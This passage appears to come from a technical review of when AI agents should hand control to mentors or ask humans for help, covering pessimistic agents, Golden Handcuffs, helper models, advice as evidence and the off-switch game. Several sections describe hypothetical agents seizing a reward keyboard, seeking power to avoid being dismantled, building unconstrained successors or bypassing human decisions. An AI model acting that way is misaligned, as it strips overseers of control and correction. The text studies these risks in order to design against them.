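If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this probability below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long period first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent makes any decisions. If its weight rises to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough. An agent this pessimistic may still rarely be willing to act without the mentor.

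A related result is that if a program within the same limits could identify the actions that the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one of them approaches zero as β approaches 1.

An agent that takes only actions its mentor might take is not necessarily an imitator, since it can still produce a pattern of actions that the mentor almost never would. In an example from the paper, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, because it must do so to match the mentor's value of 0.75 under discounting. An observer who tests whether the choices are fair will eventually become 99% certain that they are not, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice.

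### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen achieve similar caution without a pessimistic set of models. Their agent maximises ordinary expected value over the whole mixture. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. Once the agent is used to rewards near 1, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from changing its behaviour.

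The agent has one or more mentors, who can be people or trusted programs. At step t, control passes as follows:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a run of several steps, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest expected value that any policy has in its mixture. If this predicted value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. Whatever the predicted value, there is a probability of t^(−1/3) that a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a run of ln t ÷ (6(1 − γ)) steps.
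4. If neither trigger applies, the agent follows its best policy.

Suppose L is 100, and the agent compares a familiar plan with a new one. Under each plan there is some chance that the reward will be −100 at every step from now on.

| | Familiar plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step if all goes well | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chance of disaster | 0.1% | 3% |
| Value if disaster means a reward of 0 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
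| Value if disaster means a reward of −100 | 0.70 | −2.03 |

An agent that expected no reward below 0 would choose the new plan. With the handcuffs, the value of the new plan is 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 100 = −2.03, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. Even a 0.3% chance of disaster would make the new plan the worse choice.

The agent does not ask for help here, because the familiar plan still has a value of 0.70. It hands over control only when its best plan's value is −1 or lower. If p is the chance of permanent disaster, a plan's value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L = 100, a mentor therefore takes over when every plan carries a risk of about 2% or more. This might happen just after the agent sees something new.

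Unlike the variance of the return, predicted value can trigger a query when disaster is certain. However, the threshold of −1 does not detect ordinary failure. A robot that is sure it cannot open a locked door expects a reward of 0, so it keeps control and can learn how a mentor opens the door only during a random run.

Ebtekar and Cohen expect variants of this design to behave similarly. In one variant, all modelled rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some programs in the mixture stop producing output. The agent counts every missing reward as −L. The resulting expected value is a Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the mathematics for agents like AIXI.

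### How much the mentors have to do

The two triggers have different purposes. The value trigger is there for safety, and Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected number of steps on which the predicted value is −1 or lower is at most

L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is again the initial weight of the true environment. The number is finite because each such step requires the mixture to give a noticeable probability to negative rewards in the near future. When those rewards fail to appear, the models that predicted them lose weight. The agent may take extremely long to become confident that disaster will never happen, but it needs confidence only about the near future, since discounting makes later rewards count for little.

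A finite limit can still be very high. If L is 100, γ is 0.99 and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million steps.

The random trigger lets the agent learn what the mentors can achieve. A mentor's strategy may yield high reward only after many steps, so the runs have to be long, and they get longer over time. The table shows the rate and length of the runs for γ = 0.99, and the approximate fraction of time a mentor is in control.

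| Step | Chance of starting a run | Length of a run | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 | 4% |

The mentor's share of control approaches zero, as the theorem requires, but a human mentor would be in control for most of the first million steps. An agent that doesn't plan as far ahead needs less help. With γ = 0.9, runs at step 1 million last 23 steps, and the mentors are in control about 19% of the time. Plaut and colleagues also limit the number of queries, but only for an agent that can see the full state.

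In the capability theorem, a shortfall is a step from which the agent's best mentor would do better than the agent by at least a margin ε. For any ε, the number of shortfalls in the first T steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). Ignoring the small ε in the exponent, eight times as many steps allow four times as many shortfalls, so the allowed share of steps halves. Cohen and Hutter's agent had a single mentor and no such rate of improvement.

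The exponent of 2/3 comes from a trade-off in how often runs start. If they start with probability η, the mentors, some of whom may be poor, are in control for a number of steps roughly proportional to ηT. With fewer runs, the agent learns less about the good mentors, and the resulting error grows in proportion to 1/η². Setting η to T^(−1/3) makes both terms grow as T^(2/3).

Like Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem, this theorem offers no protection against traps. Its constants are also large. With L = 100, a single mentor and an environment of 1,000 bits, the bound on the total squared shortfall exceeds the largest possible total until about step 10²². Actual performance could be much better than the theorem guarantees.

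### Which events are simple enough

The safety theorem depends on how easily a program could single out the present moment. A moment's stopping probability is the chance that a program written by coin flips, which reads the agent's history piece by piece and may stop at any point, stops exactly then. A particular program of n bits has a probability of 2^(−n), so moments with a short description have a high stopping probability. For example, the first time the agent opens the red door has a shorter description than the 5,317th time, because the program for the 5,317th must also contain the number.

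Ebtekar and Cohen proved that there is a constant C such that the agent's own policy never acts when the stopping probability is C/(L + 1) or more. The policy also never takes an action that would raise the stopping probability to that level.

The argument resembles Cohen and Hutter's. For every program that stops at a given moment, the mixture contains world models that give a reward of −L forever once the program stops. These models agree with the past because the program had never stopped before. Together, their share of the mixture is at least a fixed fraction of the stopping probability. If L is large enough, that share lowers the value of every plan to −1 or below.

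It follows that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K + C′)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C′ is another constant. This result holds with certainty, while Cohen and Hutter's held only with high probability. It also does not depend on how complex the true environment is.

Each extra bit in K + C′ doubles the required L. If K + C′ is 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, L has to be about a million. The limit on the number of steps under the value trigger then rises from 7 million to about 73 billion. At 100 bits, L has to be about 10³⁰. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to determine whether the trade-off between performance and safety can suit real tasks.

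A larger L also extends the protection beyond an event's first occurrence. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent cannot cause the event until mentors or the environment have caused it at least 36 times. This extra protection is useful for events that do limited damage each time, such as dropping a glass, but not for events that can happen only once.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

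Both papers assume that the true environment is in the mixture. This assumption is nearly harmless if the mixture includes every environment that a program could simulate, as it can in both papers. It becomes serious in any practical system, which has to use a much smaller set. If the set leaves out the true environment, the performance theorems no longer apply, and the agent may become confident in a model that is only the best of those available. If the set leaves out the models in which unprecedented events end badly, the agent has no reason to avoid such events.

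This protection depends on the mentor being safe. The agent avoids being the first to cause an event, so a single mistake by the mentor can remove the protection. If the mentor once opens the wrong valve and, by luck, nothing bad happens, the models that predicted permanent disaster were wrong, so the agent may now open the valve itself.

The mentor must also act safely in situations that the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as a question for further study, because each mentor inherits the results of others' actions. For example, a careful driver may still cause an accident if they take the wheel halfway through a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre.

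The mentor only has to know one safe thing to do, and doesn't have to recognise danger. In some other methods, a person watches the agent and blocks harmful actions, which fails if the person doesn't see where a clever sequence of actions is leading. Cohen and Hutter argue that people can often be trusted not to stumble into a complicated failure, even if they couldn't identify it in advance.

**Dangerous events are simple to describe.** The designer needs only an upper limit on the description's length or on the computing time needed to recognise the event, but even that may be hard to estimate. "The agent presses the red button" is easy to recognise, while recognising "the agent does something that will probably lead to a war in ten years" might require a program that can predict politics. The theorem covers both in principle, but the second may need a far higher L.

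The description must also refer only to what is in the agent's history. In the earlier example of identical rope bridges, 1 in 50 is rotten. If a warning sign always precedes a rotten bridge, the theorems cover the event "crossing after seeing the sign". If nothing distinguishes the bridges, the theorems don't cover "crossing a rotten bridge", because no program could recognise that event from the agent's observations. They do cover "crossing a bridge", but that event has a precedent as soon as the mentor crosses one. Both papers also model the mentor as a policy that depends on the history alone, so the theorems don't cover a mentor who can see the rot.

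The agent treats novelty as a sign of danger, but it cannot tell good novelty from bad. Some moments even count as novel when nothing has changed. For example, step 1,048,576 can trigger a handover more easily than the steps around it because it is 2²⁰, which makes it easy to single out. More seriously, a result that no mentor could achieve may be an unprecedented event, and then the agent will not achieve it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal methods can establish that they are safe.

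Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic that an agent can outperform a human mentor. They argue informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations support with 99% confidence, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. But the safety calculations above require a β much closer to 1, and far fewer patterns will be supported with that much confidence.

### Tampering with rewards and building successors

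Caution about novelty may also prevent an agent from tampering with its own reward. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operators enter its rewards on a keyboard. Two world models fit the data equally well, one in which the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and one in which it depends on which keys are pressed. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both models into account would expect little reward from seizing it, because that would displease the operators. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

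The Golden Handcuffs agent plans as if it would never lose control to a mentor, so it calculates no benefit from preventing a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with a proposal for an agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing. Such an agent might learn that people dismantle machines that appear to be switched off, and seek power to protect itself. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust, because the trigger for a handover is internal and a mentor can step in when something unexpected goes wrong, but they do not prove this.

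They also leave open the problem that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor could count as an unprecedented event, but only if L were large enough for its description and no mentor had done anything similar, such as starting another program.

### Attempts at a computable version

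Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent's choices when every individual model is computable. It looks ahead far enough that later rewards hardly matter and considers every possible future up to that point. With γ = 0.95 and an allowed error of 0.01, it must look 90 steps ahead. Even if each step had only six possible combinations of action, observation and reward, it would have to consider about 10⁷⁰ futures. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their own agent could also be made computable, though still very slow, by protecting it only against events that a program can recognise quickly.

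A team mentored by Cohen at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, built a simpler version in 2021. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes the method, called DistQL. The agent keeps a distribution over each action's Q-value and judges the action by a low quantile instead of the average. Suppose the Q-value of an untested action could be anywhere between 0.30 and 1.00, and that of a familiar action between 0.55 and 0.65. The untested action has a higher average (0.65 against 0.60) but a lower 5% quantile (0.34 against 0.56), so the agent chooses the familiar action.

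The team tested DistQL in a small grid with cliffs around the edge, where stepping off meant zero reward forever. The agent never fell, eventually stopped asking for help, and did better than its mentor, though the mentor chose safe actions at random and so was easy to outperform. The test used a finite grid and a table of Q-values instead of whole histories, so it shows that a low quantile can produce cautious behaviour, but not that the method works with hidden state. The project's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the grid version as finished, a version for continuous problems as in progress, and a faithful Bayesian version as on hold.

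*Safety cases for Pessimism*, by Cohen, proposes a version of the pessimistic agent for neural networks. One network, the adversary, is trained to learn a world model that gives the agent low rewards while still fitting the observed data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this world model, where it can try new actions and see bad results without causing harm. Allowing the adversary's model to fit the data less closely makes the agent more pessimistic.

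If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end in disaster, the agent can do nothing. Cohen suggests adding data about actions that turned out well, and being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying. He also argues that an agent that is too cautious to be useful has failed harmlessly. That is true if the agent can stop safely, but less so if it is driving a car on a motorway or controlling a patient's treatment. The essay reports no experiments.

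Ebtekar and Cohen point to research suggesting that large neural networks succeed because they approximate AIXI's preference for simple explanations. If so, existing training methods might be adapted to build Golden Handcuffs. But the guarantees depend on unlikely models in which a new event leads to disaster, and a network can predict familiar situations very well without representing any such model. In Khan and Šiljak's pushing robot, for example, the networks' predictions differed less from one another when the floor became slippery, even though they had become less accurate. A trigger based on predicted value would fail in the same way if the network gave the new situation a confident, high value.

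## Experts who err, are absent or know different things

The guarantees for pessimistic agents assume an expert who is always available and never causes a disaster. Real experts may be unavailable, give a wrong answer, or lack a fact that the agent has. Each of these problems changes how useful a query is, so a query rule tuned for a perfect expert needs a different correction for each.

### Helpers who may be out or mistaken

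Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, model a robot that moves around an office building and sometimes loses track of where it is. It has no supervisor, so it asks the people whose offices it passes. They can tell the robot where it is but not where to go, so these are state queries. The model is called a human observation provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP. It describes the person at each location by three numbers:

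- their availability α, the probability that they answer at all;
- their accuracy η, the probability that an answer is correct;
- the query cost, which the robot pays only if they answer.

A person with an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9 gives a correct answer 63% of the time, a wrong one 7% of the time and none 30% of the time. Asking again doesn't help, because a person, unlike a noisy sensor, would repeat the same answer. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action that isn't a query.

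In the test problem, the robot heads for one of two rooms and reaches the intended one 75% of the time, but it can't tell which room it is in. One exit from each room earns +10 and the other −10, and the good exit in one room is the bad exit in the other. A robot that never asks assumes it is in the intended room and earns 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 on average. Suppose both occupants have the same availability and accuracy, a wrong answer names the other room, and an answer costs 1. For an accuracy of at least 0.75, asking changes the average reward by

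α × [20 × (η − 0.75) − 1]

With perfect accuracy, the gain is 4α. Lower availability only shrinks this gain, but accuracy below 80% turns it into a loss. A trigger tuned for a perfect expert would send a query in every case, because the expected loss of 5 from acting alone exceeds the query cost of 1.

### Learning who answers

The robot rarely knows these numbers in advance. Rosenthal and colleagues' learning algorithm, LM-HOP, estimates them while the robot works, mixing the current best policy with random actions. After each query, the robot adjusts its estimates for every place it might be, in proportion to its belief that it is there. If it gets no answer when it is 75% sure that it is in the first room and 25% sure that it is in the second, it counts three quarters of a missed answer against the first occupant and one quarter against the second. The robot may therefore underestimate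 the availability of someone who is always in because a neighbour is always out, and its estimates may never become exactly right.

The robot computes a new policy only when a statistical test shows that an estimate has changed significantly. In one experiment, it started by assuming that nobody would answer. After 5,000 runs, it estimated the two availabilities at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. It recomputed its policy 20 to 30 times, or 30 to 40 times when it also had to learn accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues report that earlier methods such as MEDUSA needed between a thousand and a million policy computations on problems of similar size.

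However, learning reduced reward substantially. LM-HOP earned 3.0 on average, compared with 5.6 for the best policy when availability and accuracy were known, and −0.2 for a robot that only explored. A robot that always followed its current best policy earned 4.7, but Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP because that robot did very badly whenever it first chose the route with the less available person. LM-HOP also earned less than a robot that never asked, which averaged 5.

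They also planned a route through a model of their own building, using availability data from a survey of 78 offices. The route was longer than the shortest path but passed more people who were likely to be in their offices.

### How asking affects the helper

An expert's availability also depends on when and how often the robot asks. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), 140 people did timed tasks in a virtual office while a robot asked them to lead it to a room. They led it to the right room in 29% of cases and ignored it in 45%.

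The researchers used these data to fit a model with three factors: the person's general helpfulness, how busy they are, and how often the robot has asked at recent meetings. In this model, a person of average helpfulness helps 49% of the time when free. If they have barely enough time to help and still finish their own task, they help 24% of the time when the robot asks at one meeting in five, and 11% when it asks at every meeting.

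In a second experiment with 100 people, a robot that used all three factors earned about 1.5 times as much reward as one that modelled only individual differences, as a HOP-POMDP does. It also made fewer requests and received slightly more help.

A robot can also learn to predict whether help will be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on records of simulated exploration to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person stepped in. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot while checking the objects it had detected. The robot sent 10.7 alerts per session and explored 678 square metres with the learned policy, compared with 17.0 alerts and 596 square metres with fixed thresholds for slow or stalled progress.

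The learned policy differed from the thresholds in several ways, but a simulation isolated the effect of predicting helpfulness. With simulated novice helpers, the robot explored 12.0 square metres in the ten seconds after an alert, compared with 8.1 when the researchers trained the policy without that prediction.

A robot whose trigger is tuned for an expert who is always available has no incentive to save requests for when they matter. It may use up a busy person's goodwill on minor problems and then get no answer to an urgent one. It also has no incentive to prefer a route where help is available, a choice it has to make before it becomes uncertain.

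### Treating advice as evidence

Even when an expert answers, the agent has to decide how much to trust the answer. It can follow the advice or treat it as evidence about the world. In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) give the example of an air-traffic controller who recommends a left turn to a pilot who knows there is another aircraft to the left. The pilot should consider what would make that turn sensible, such as high ground ahead.

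Their agent treats a suggested action as an extra observation of the hidden state. It assumes that the adviser shares its goals and sees the state, and that better actions are more likely suggestions:

P(suggestion σ | state s) ∝ exp(λ × Q(s, σ))

λ measures the adviser's reliability. At λ = 0 the adviser suggests actions at random, and when λ is large it almost always suggests the best one. If three actions have Q-values of 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 1 suggests them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

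An agent that treats an adviser's suggestions as evidence remembers what it learns from each one, so it needs fewer of them. In one version of the rock-sampling problem, such an agent earned an average of 16.4 with 2.8 corrections per run. An agent that obeyed the all-knowing adviser earned 16.9 but needed 8.4 corrections, and an agent without advice earned 10.1.

### One surprising suggestion

The 2022 agent needs a fixed value for the adviser's reliability, much as the 2012 Bayes-risk agent needed a fixed error rate. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) removes this requirement by making reliability part of the hidden state. The agent keeps a joint belief about the world and the adviser's reliability, and updates both after each suggestion.

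Suppose the tiger agent has heard two growls from the left, so it believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is there. It also believes with probability 0.8 that its adviser is good. A good adviser names the safe door 90% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time, while a useless one picks among the three actions at random. The adviser now says "open the left-hand door".

| Tiger | Adviser | Belief before | Chance of this advice | Belief after |
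|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Good | 0.776 | 0.05 | 0.305 |
| Left | Useless | 0.194 | 0.33 | 0.509 |
| Right | Good | 0.024 | 0.90 | 0.170 |
| Right | Useless | 0.006 | 0.33 | 0.016 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to one. The advice lowers the belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.97 to 0.81, and the belief that the adviser is good from 0.80 to 0.48. Opening the right-hand door was worth +6.7 on average before the advice and is now worth −10.4, so the agent listens again. An agent that obeyed the advice would have met the tiger with probability 0.81.

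The next growl also changes the agent's trust in the adviser. A growl from the left is evidence against the advice, so trust falls to 0.40. If the growl comes from the right, trust recovers to 0.68.

An adviser may also become tired or be replaced, so the agent can assume a small chance at each step that the adviser's type has changed. With a 5% chance per step and no new advice, a trust of 0.80 in the tiger example would fall to about 0.60 after ten steps. The agent then notices a change sooner, but it also gradually forgets what it has learned about an adviser who stays the same.

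### Deciding when to ask an adviser of unknown quality

In the experiments, the agent considers reliability levels λ of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Asking is an ordinary action with a penalty. The designer can also limit the number of questions by adding a counter to the visible part of the state, which lets the agent plan when to use its remaining questions. The agent predicts what an adviser would suggest using Q-values from a version of the problem in which it cannot ask.

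One test is a chase on a grid. The agent loses 1 point per move, gains 10 for tagging an opponent it usually can't see, and loses 10 for a failed attempt. The table gives the average reward per chase, with the number of questions in brackets. An agent that never asked scored −10.8.

| Adviser | Agent that assumes λ = 5 | Agent that learns λ |
|---|---|---|
| Random (λ = 0) | −15.0 (21.6) | −11.3 (0.3) |
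| Poor (λ = 1) | −11.7 (9.2) | −11.0 (5.3) |
| Fair (λ = 2) | −9.4 (5.7) | −9.1 (4.5) |
| Very good (λ = 10) | −7.1 (3.2) | −7.1 (3.0) |

The learning agent matched the trusting one when the adviser was very good and lost much less when the adviser was random. With a random or poor adviser, it still did slightly worse than an agent that never asked. A version that allowed for changes in the adviser's reliability asked the random adviser 5.8 times per chase and earned −12.6.

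The learning agent also did well with an adviser that did not fit its model. This adviser gave advice only when the opponent was near certain walls, and the agent scored about −7.4.

The opposite problem appeared in rock sampling, where each question carried a penalty of 1 and the learning agents never asked, even when the adviser was very good. With that adviser, an agent that assumed the adviser was good earned 11.8, compared with 10.2 for one that took no advice. The learning agents missed this gain because, without asking, they got no evidence that could raise their trust in the adviser.

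None of the five levels describes an adviser who deliberately misleads. Asmar and Kochenderfer warned in 2022 that their method can cope with poor suggestions but not hostile ones.

A trigger tuned for a perfect expert can fail badly when the advice is poor. Useless answers don't reduce the agent's uncertainty, and can increase it, so the agent asks again. In the chase, the trusting agent asked the random adviser almost seven times as often as the very good one.

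### When the agent knows something the expert doesn't

An expert can be available and make no errors but still lack information that the agent has. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, provides a simple model for studying this case. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow or stop the action. It shares the human's goals but is unsure what they are. If the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows, and waiting carries no penalty, the robot never does worse by waiting.

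In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the agent each see something the other can't. In their main example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff for running the code. The payoff for not running it is 0.

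| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the code type. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so the human allows it. The average payoff is 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting for the human only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth +1 on average, and the human stops modern code on version 1.0, where it would crash the computer. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, which Garber and colleagues show is the best result possible without communication. The agent bypasses the human in half the cases, even though both want the same outcome and the human makes no mistakes.

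Giving the human more information can make the agent wait less often for the human's decision. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the agent's best policy is to run one of the two code types without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

### What communication changes

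If the agent in the file example can tell the human which code it has, the agent can always wait, and the average payoff rises to 2. The human could instead tell the agent the version and let it decide, with the same result. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, whichever side receives everything the other has observed can make the decision alone.

The effect of partial communication is less predictable. In one family of games, the agent has three possible observations. It always waits if it can't send messages, and it can always wait if it has three messages. With only two, its best policy is to wait after either of two rare observations, using the messages to tell the human which one it saw, and to act alone after the common one. Making the two rare observations rarer can bring the probability of waiting arbitrarily close to zero.

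An agent's choice to wait can give the human information. In the file example, a human who knows the agent's policy can infer from a request that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which the human doesn't draw such an inference. A warehouse robot has detected that a shelf is damaged. Its planned grasp would have an average payoff of −840 because of the damage, compared with +430 on a sound shelf. The operator can't see the damage and thinks it has a probability of 30%, so the operator values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

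This operator would let the robot go ahead if it asked, so asking would only incur the penalty of 100. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the load falls. If the operator understood a request as a warning, they would stop the grasp. Even if the robot thought there was only a 50% chance that its operator would want to stop, the expected gain from asking would be 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. But a request works as a warning only if the robot rarely asks when the shelf is sound.

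These results don't show that an agent should be free to bypass people. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in the game may leave out some of what the human cares about, so a designer may accept a lower payoff to keep the human in control. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) prioritises human control in an adapted version of the game by changing what the agent maximises, so that it always lets people correct it or switch it off.

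A trigger tuned for a perfect expert overestimates the benefit of asking when the expert lacks the agent's information. A perfect expert would run legacy code on version 1.0 and stop it on version 2.0, earning an average of 1.5. Acting alone earns 1, so the trigger's estimate of the value of asking is 0.5. But a human who can't tell which type of code it is would stop it on version 1.0 and run it on version 2.0, earning an average of −0.5, so asking is 1.5 worse than acting alone. If the agent includes the code type in its request, asking is worth 0.5.

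## How these methods have been tested

Proofs about when to ask the expert depend on assumptions that often don't hold in real tasks, so designers also need experiments. Many studies report only the average reward or success rate after training, which leaves out much of what designers need to know.

A test should report how well the agent performs with different numbers of expert queries, because an agent that consults a good expert at every step will nearly always score well. It should also count harm during learning. If two driving agents each crash on 1% of trips after training, they will look equally safe in a test of the finished agents, even if one crashed 20 times while learning and the other 400 times.

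Researchers can test whether a trigger asks for help at useful times by comparing an agent that uses it with agents that ask equally often, but at random times or regular intervals. Because all the agents get the same amount of help, any difference in performance comes from the timing. Researchers should also test the agent in environments it did not encounter in training, where its uncertainty estimates are least reliable and it may need help most.

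### Return against queries

The curve of return against queries plots the agent's average return against the average number of queries it makes per episode. To draw it, researchers set the trigger's threshold at many levels, from one where the agent never asks to one where it always does, and run many episodes at each. Two methods can swap rank along the curve, as in this invented example:

| Queries per episode | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
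|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with method A | 40 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Return with method B | 40 | 46 | 64 | 85 |
| Return when asking at random | 40 | 46 | 55 | 70 |

Method A finds the two moments where a single answer helps most but gains little from further queries. Method B asks for guidance throughout a long manoeuvre, which helps only if the agent can keep asking until the end. If a study allowed only two queries, A would do better and B might appear no better than chance. Allowing ten queries would reverse the ranking.

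The ranking also depends on the penalty per query, c. A with two queries is worth 60 − 2c and B with ten is worth 85 − 10c, so B is better only if c is below about 3.1.

Singi and colleagues plotted the performance of their agent, HULA, against the number of calls it made to the expert. When part of the state was hidden, HULA's advantage over agents trained with a penalty for each call depended on how many calls were allowed. The curves count only calls made at deployment, so they leave out the calls that the penalty-trained agents made during training.

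Testing a single query cost has the same weakness as testing a single budget. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that has failed at a task either carries out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first asks a person one question. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs a further 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

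acting alone: 11 − 10p

asking first: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should ask if p is below 0.59. If the penalty for asking were 5, it should ask only if p were below 0.35. Asking would therefore look like a good decision in one experiment but not in the other for a robot that is right 40% of the time.

Also, not every query changes the agent's action. In *ASK in the Dark*, Monteiro and colleagues counted how often the expert, a language model, chose a different action from the agent. In the two navigation tasks this happened at only 1–2% of steps, yet these changes produced the large gain in the four-room maze. Letting the language model choose every action in that maze worked about as well, so the trigger's advantage there was needing fewer queries.

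### Unfamiliar tasks and an expert the agent has never met

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent or the expert chooses the action. The agent has mastered an easier set of tasks and is tested on harder or altered versions that the expert handles well, such as a larger maze or objects with new shapes and colours.

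The main rule is that no expert is available during training. The designer also has no access to the test tasks, and has to choose a trigger and its threshold without seeing the agent and the expert work together. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this setting YRC-0, where YRC stands for "yield and request control".

Danesh and colleagues set the thresholds by simulating the test on the training tasks. The agent, which has mastered these tasks, acts as the expert, and a weaker copy with less training acts as the agent. They try a range of thresholds and keep the one that works best. The simulation requires knowing the agent's average return in the test. It also requires a copy that is weak to about the right degree, and the researchers left out environments where they could not produce one, so the results may overstate how well the simulation would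 work elsewhere.

The environments are 3 grid-navigation tasks, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and all the experts are programs. The formal problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, although the agent sees only part of the grid in the grid tasks.

For each step the expert is in control, the researchers subtract a penalty equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that always defers earns about zero. To cover a range of penalties, they calculate the return at six values of α and use the area under the resulting curve as the score. This score favors methods that work well at many values of α, but it doesn't show when one method is better at some values and worse at others, as with methods A and B.

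No method performed best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking the expert at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. Triggers based on the agent's confidence in its actions, such as the gap between its two highest action probabilities, did significantly better in 10 environments than a novelty detector, which learns a compact region containing familiar inputs and calls the expert when an input falls outside it.

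Danesh and colleagues estimated the best possible result by using reinforcement learning to train coordination policies with full access to the expert and the test tasks. In a box-packing task, the worst of these policies scored 0.83, while the best ordinary method scored 0.73. On the other four robot-arm tasks, the gap was between about 21% and 40%. Simple triggers came close to this estimated best result in three environments, including a grid where stepping into lava is fatal.

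Choosing thresholds by their true test performance instead of by the rehearsal made little difference in most environments, so the thresholds were mostly well chosen. Replacing the simple triggers with the fully informed policies brought large improvements in 10 environments. The weakness was therefore relying on one threshold for one score.

The fully informed policies also did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observation instead of only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to act alone does not learn information about when it needs help in a form that is easy to extract. This is a problem for any trigger that measures uncertainty from the network's own outputs.

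### A robot that alerts its supervisor

Jiang and colleagues model their exploring robot's choice of when to ask for help as a POMDP with two actions, continuing alone and sending an alert. The hidden state includes the condition of the robot's navigation, the difficulty of its surroundings, the supervisor's expertise and whether help would be useful now. The robot uses a neural network with memory to summarise the last 100 time steps, rather than calculating a belief about the hidden state. The summary covers the robot's movement, its progress and maps of nearby obstacles.

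The policy learned from records of 134 exploration episodes in simulated tunnels, without trying out its own decisions. This creates a risk for ordinary Q-learning, which may overestimate an action that the records rarely contain and never discover the error. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty for high Q-values on such actions. The network minimises

Q-value error + 0.5 × (helpfulness error + autonomy error) + overestimation penalty

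The helpfulness and autonomy terms are the errors in the network's predictions of progress with and without help. These predictions shape its summary of the situation, but only the Q-values determine when to send an alert.

The robot receives a reward of +1 for a step with progress and −1 for a step without it. If it sends an alert, a person responds, and progress follows, the reward is between 6 and 11. An alert can therefore earn a high reward even if the robot would have made the same progress alone. To test whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 randomly chosen situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. Help was therefore useful on average, but this test doesn't show that the policy had learned to send alerts when help was most useful.

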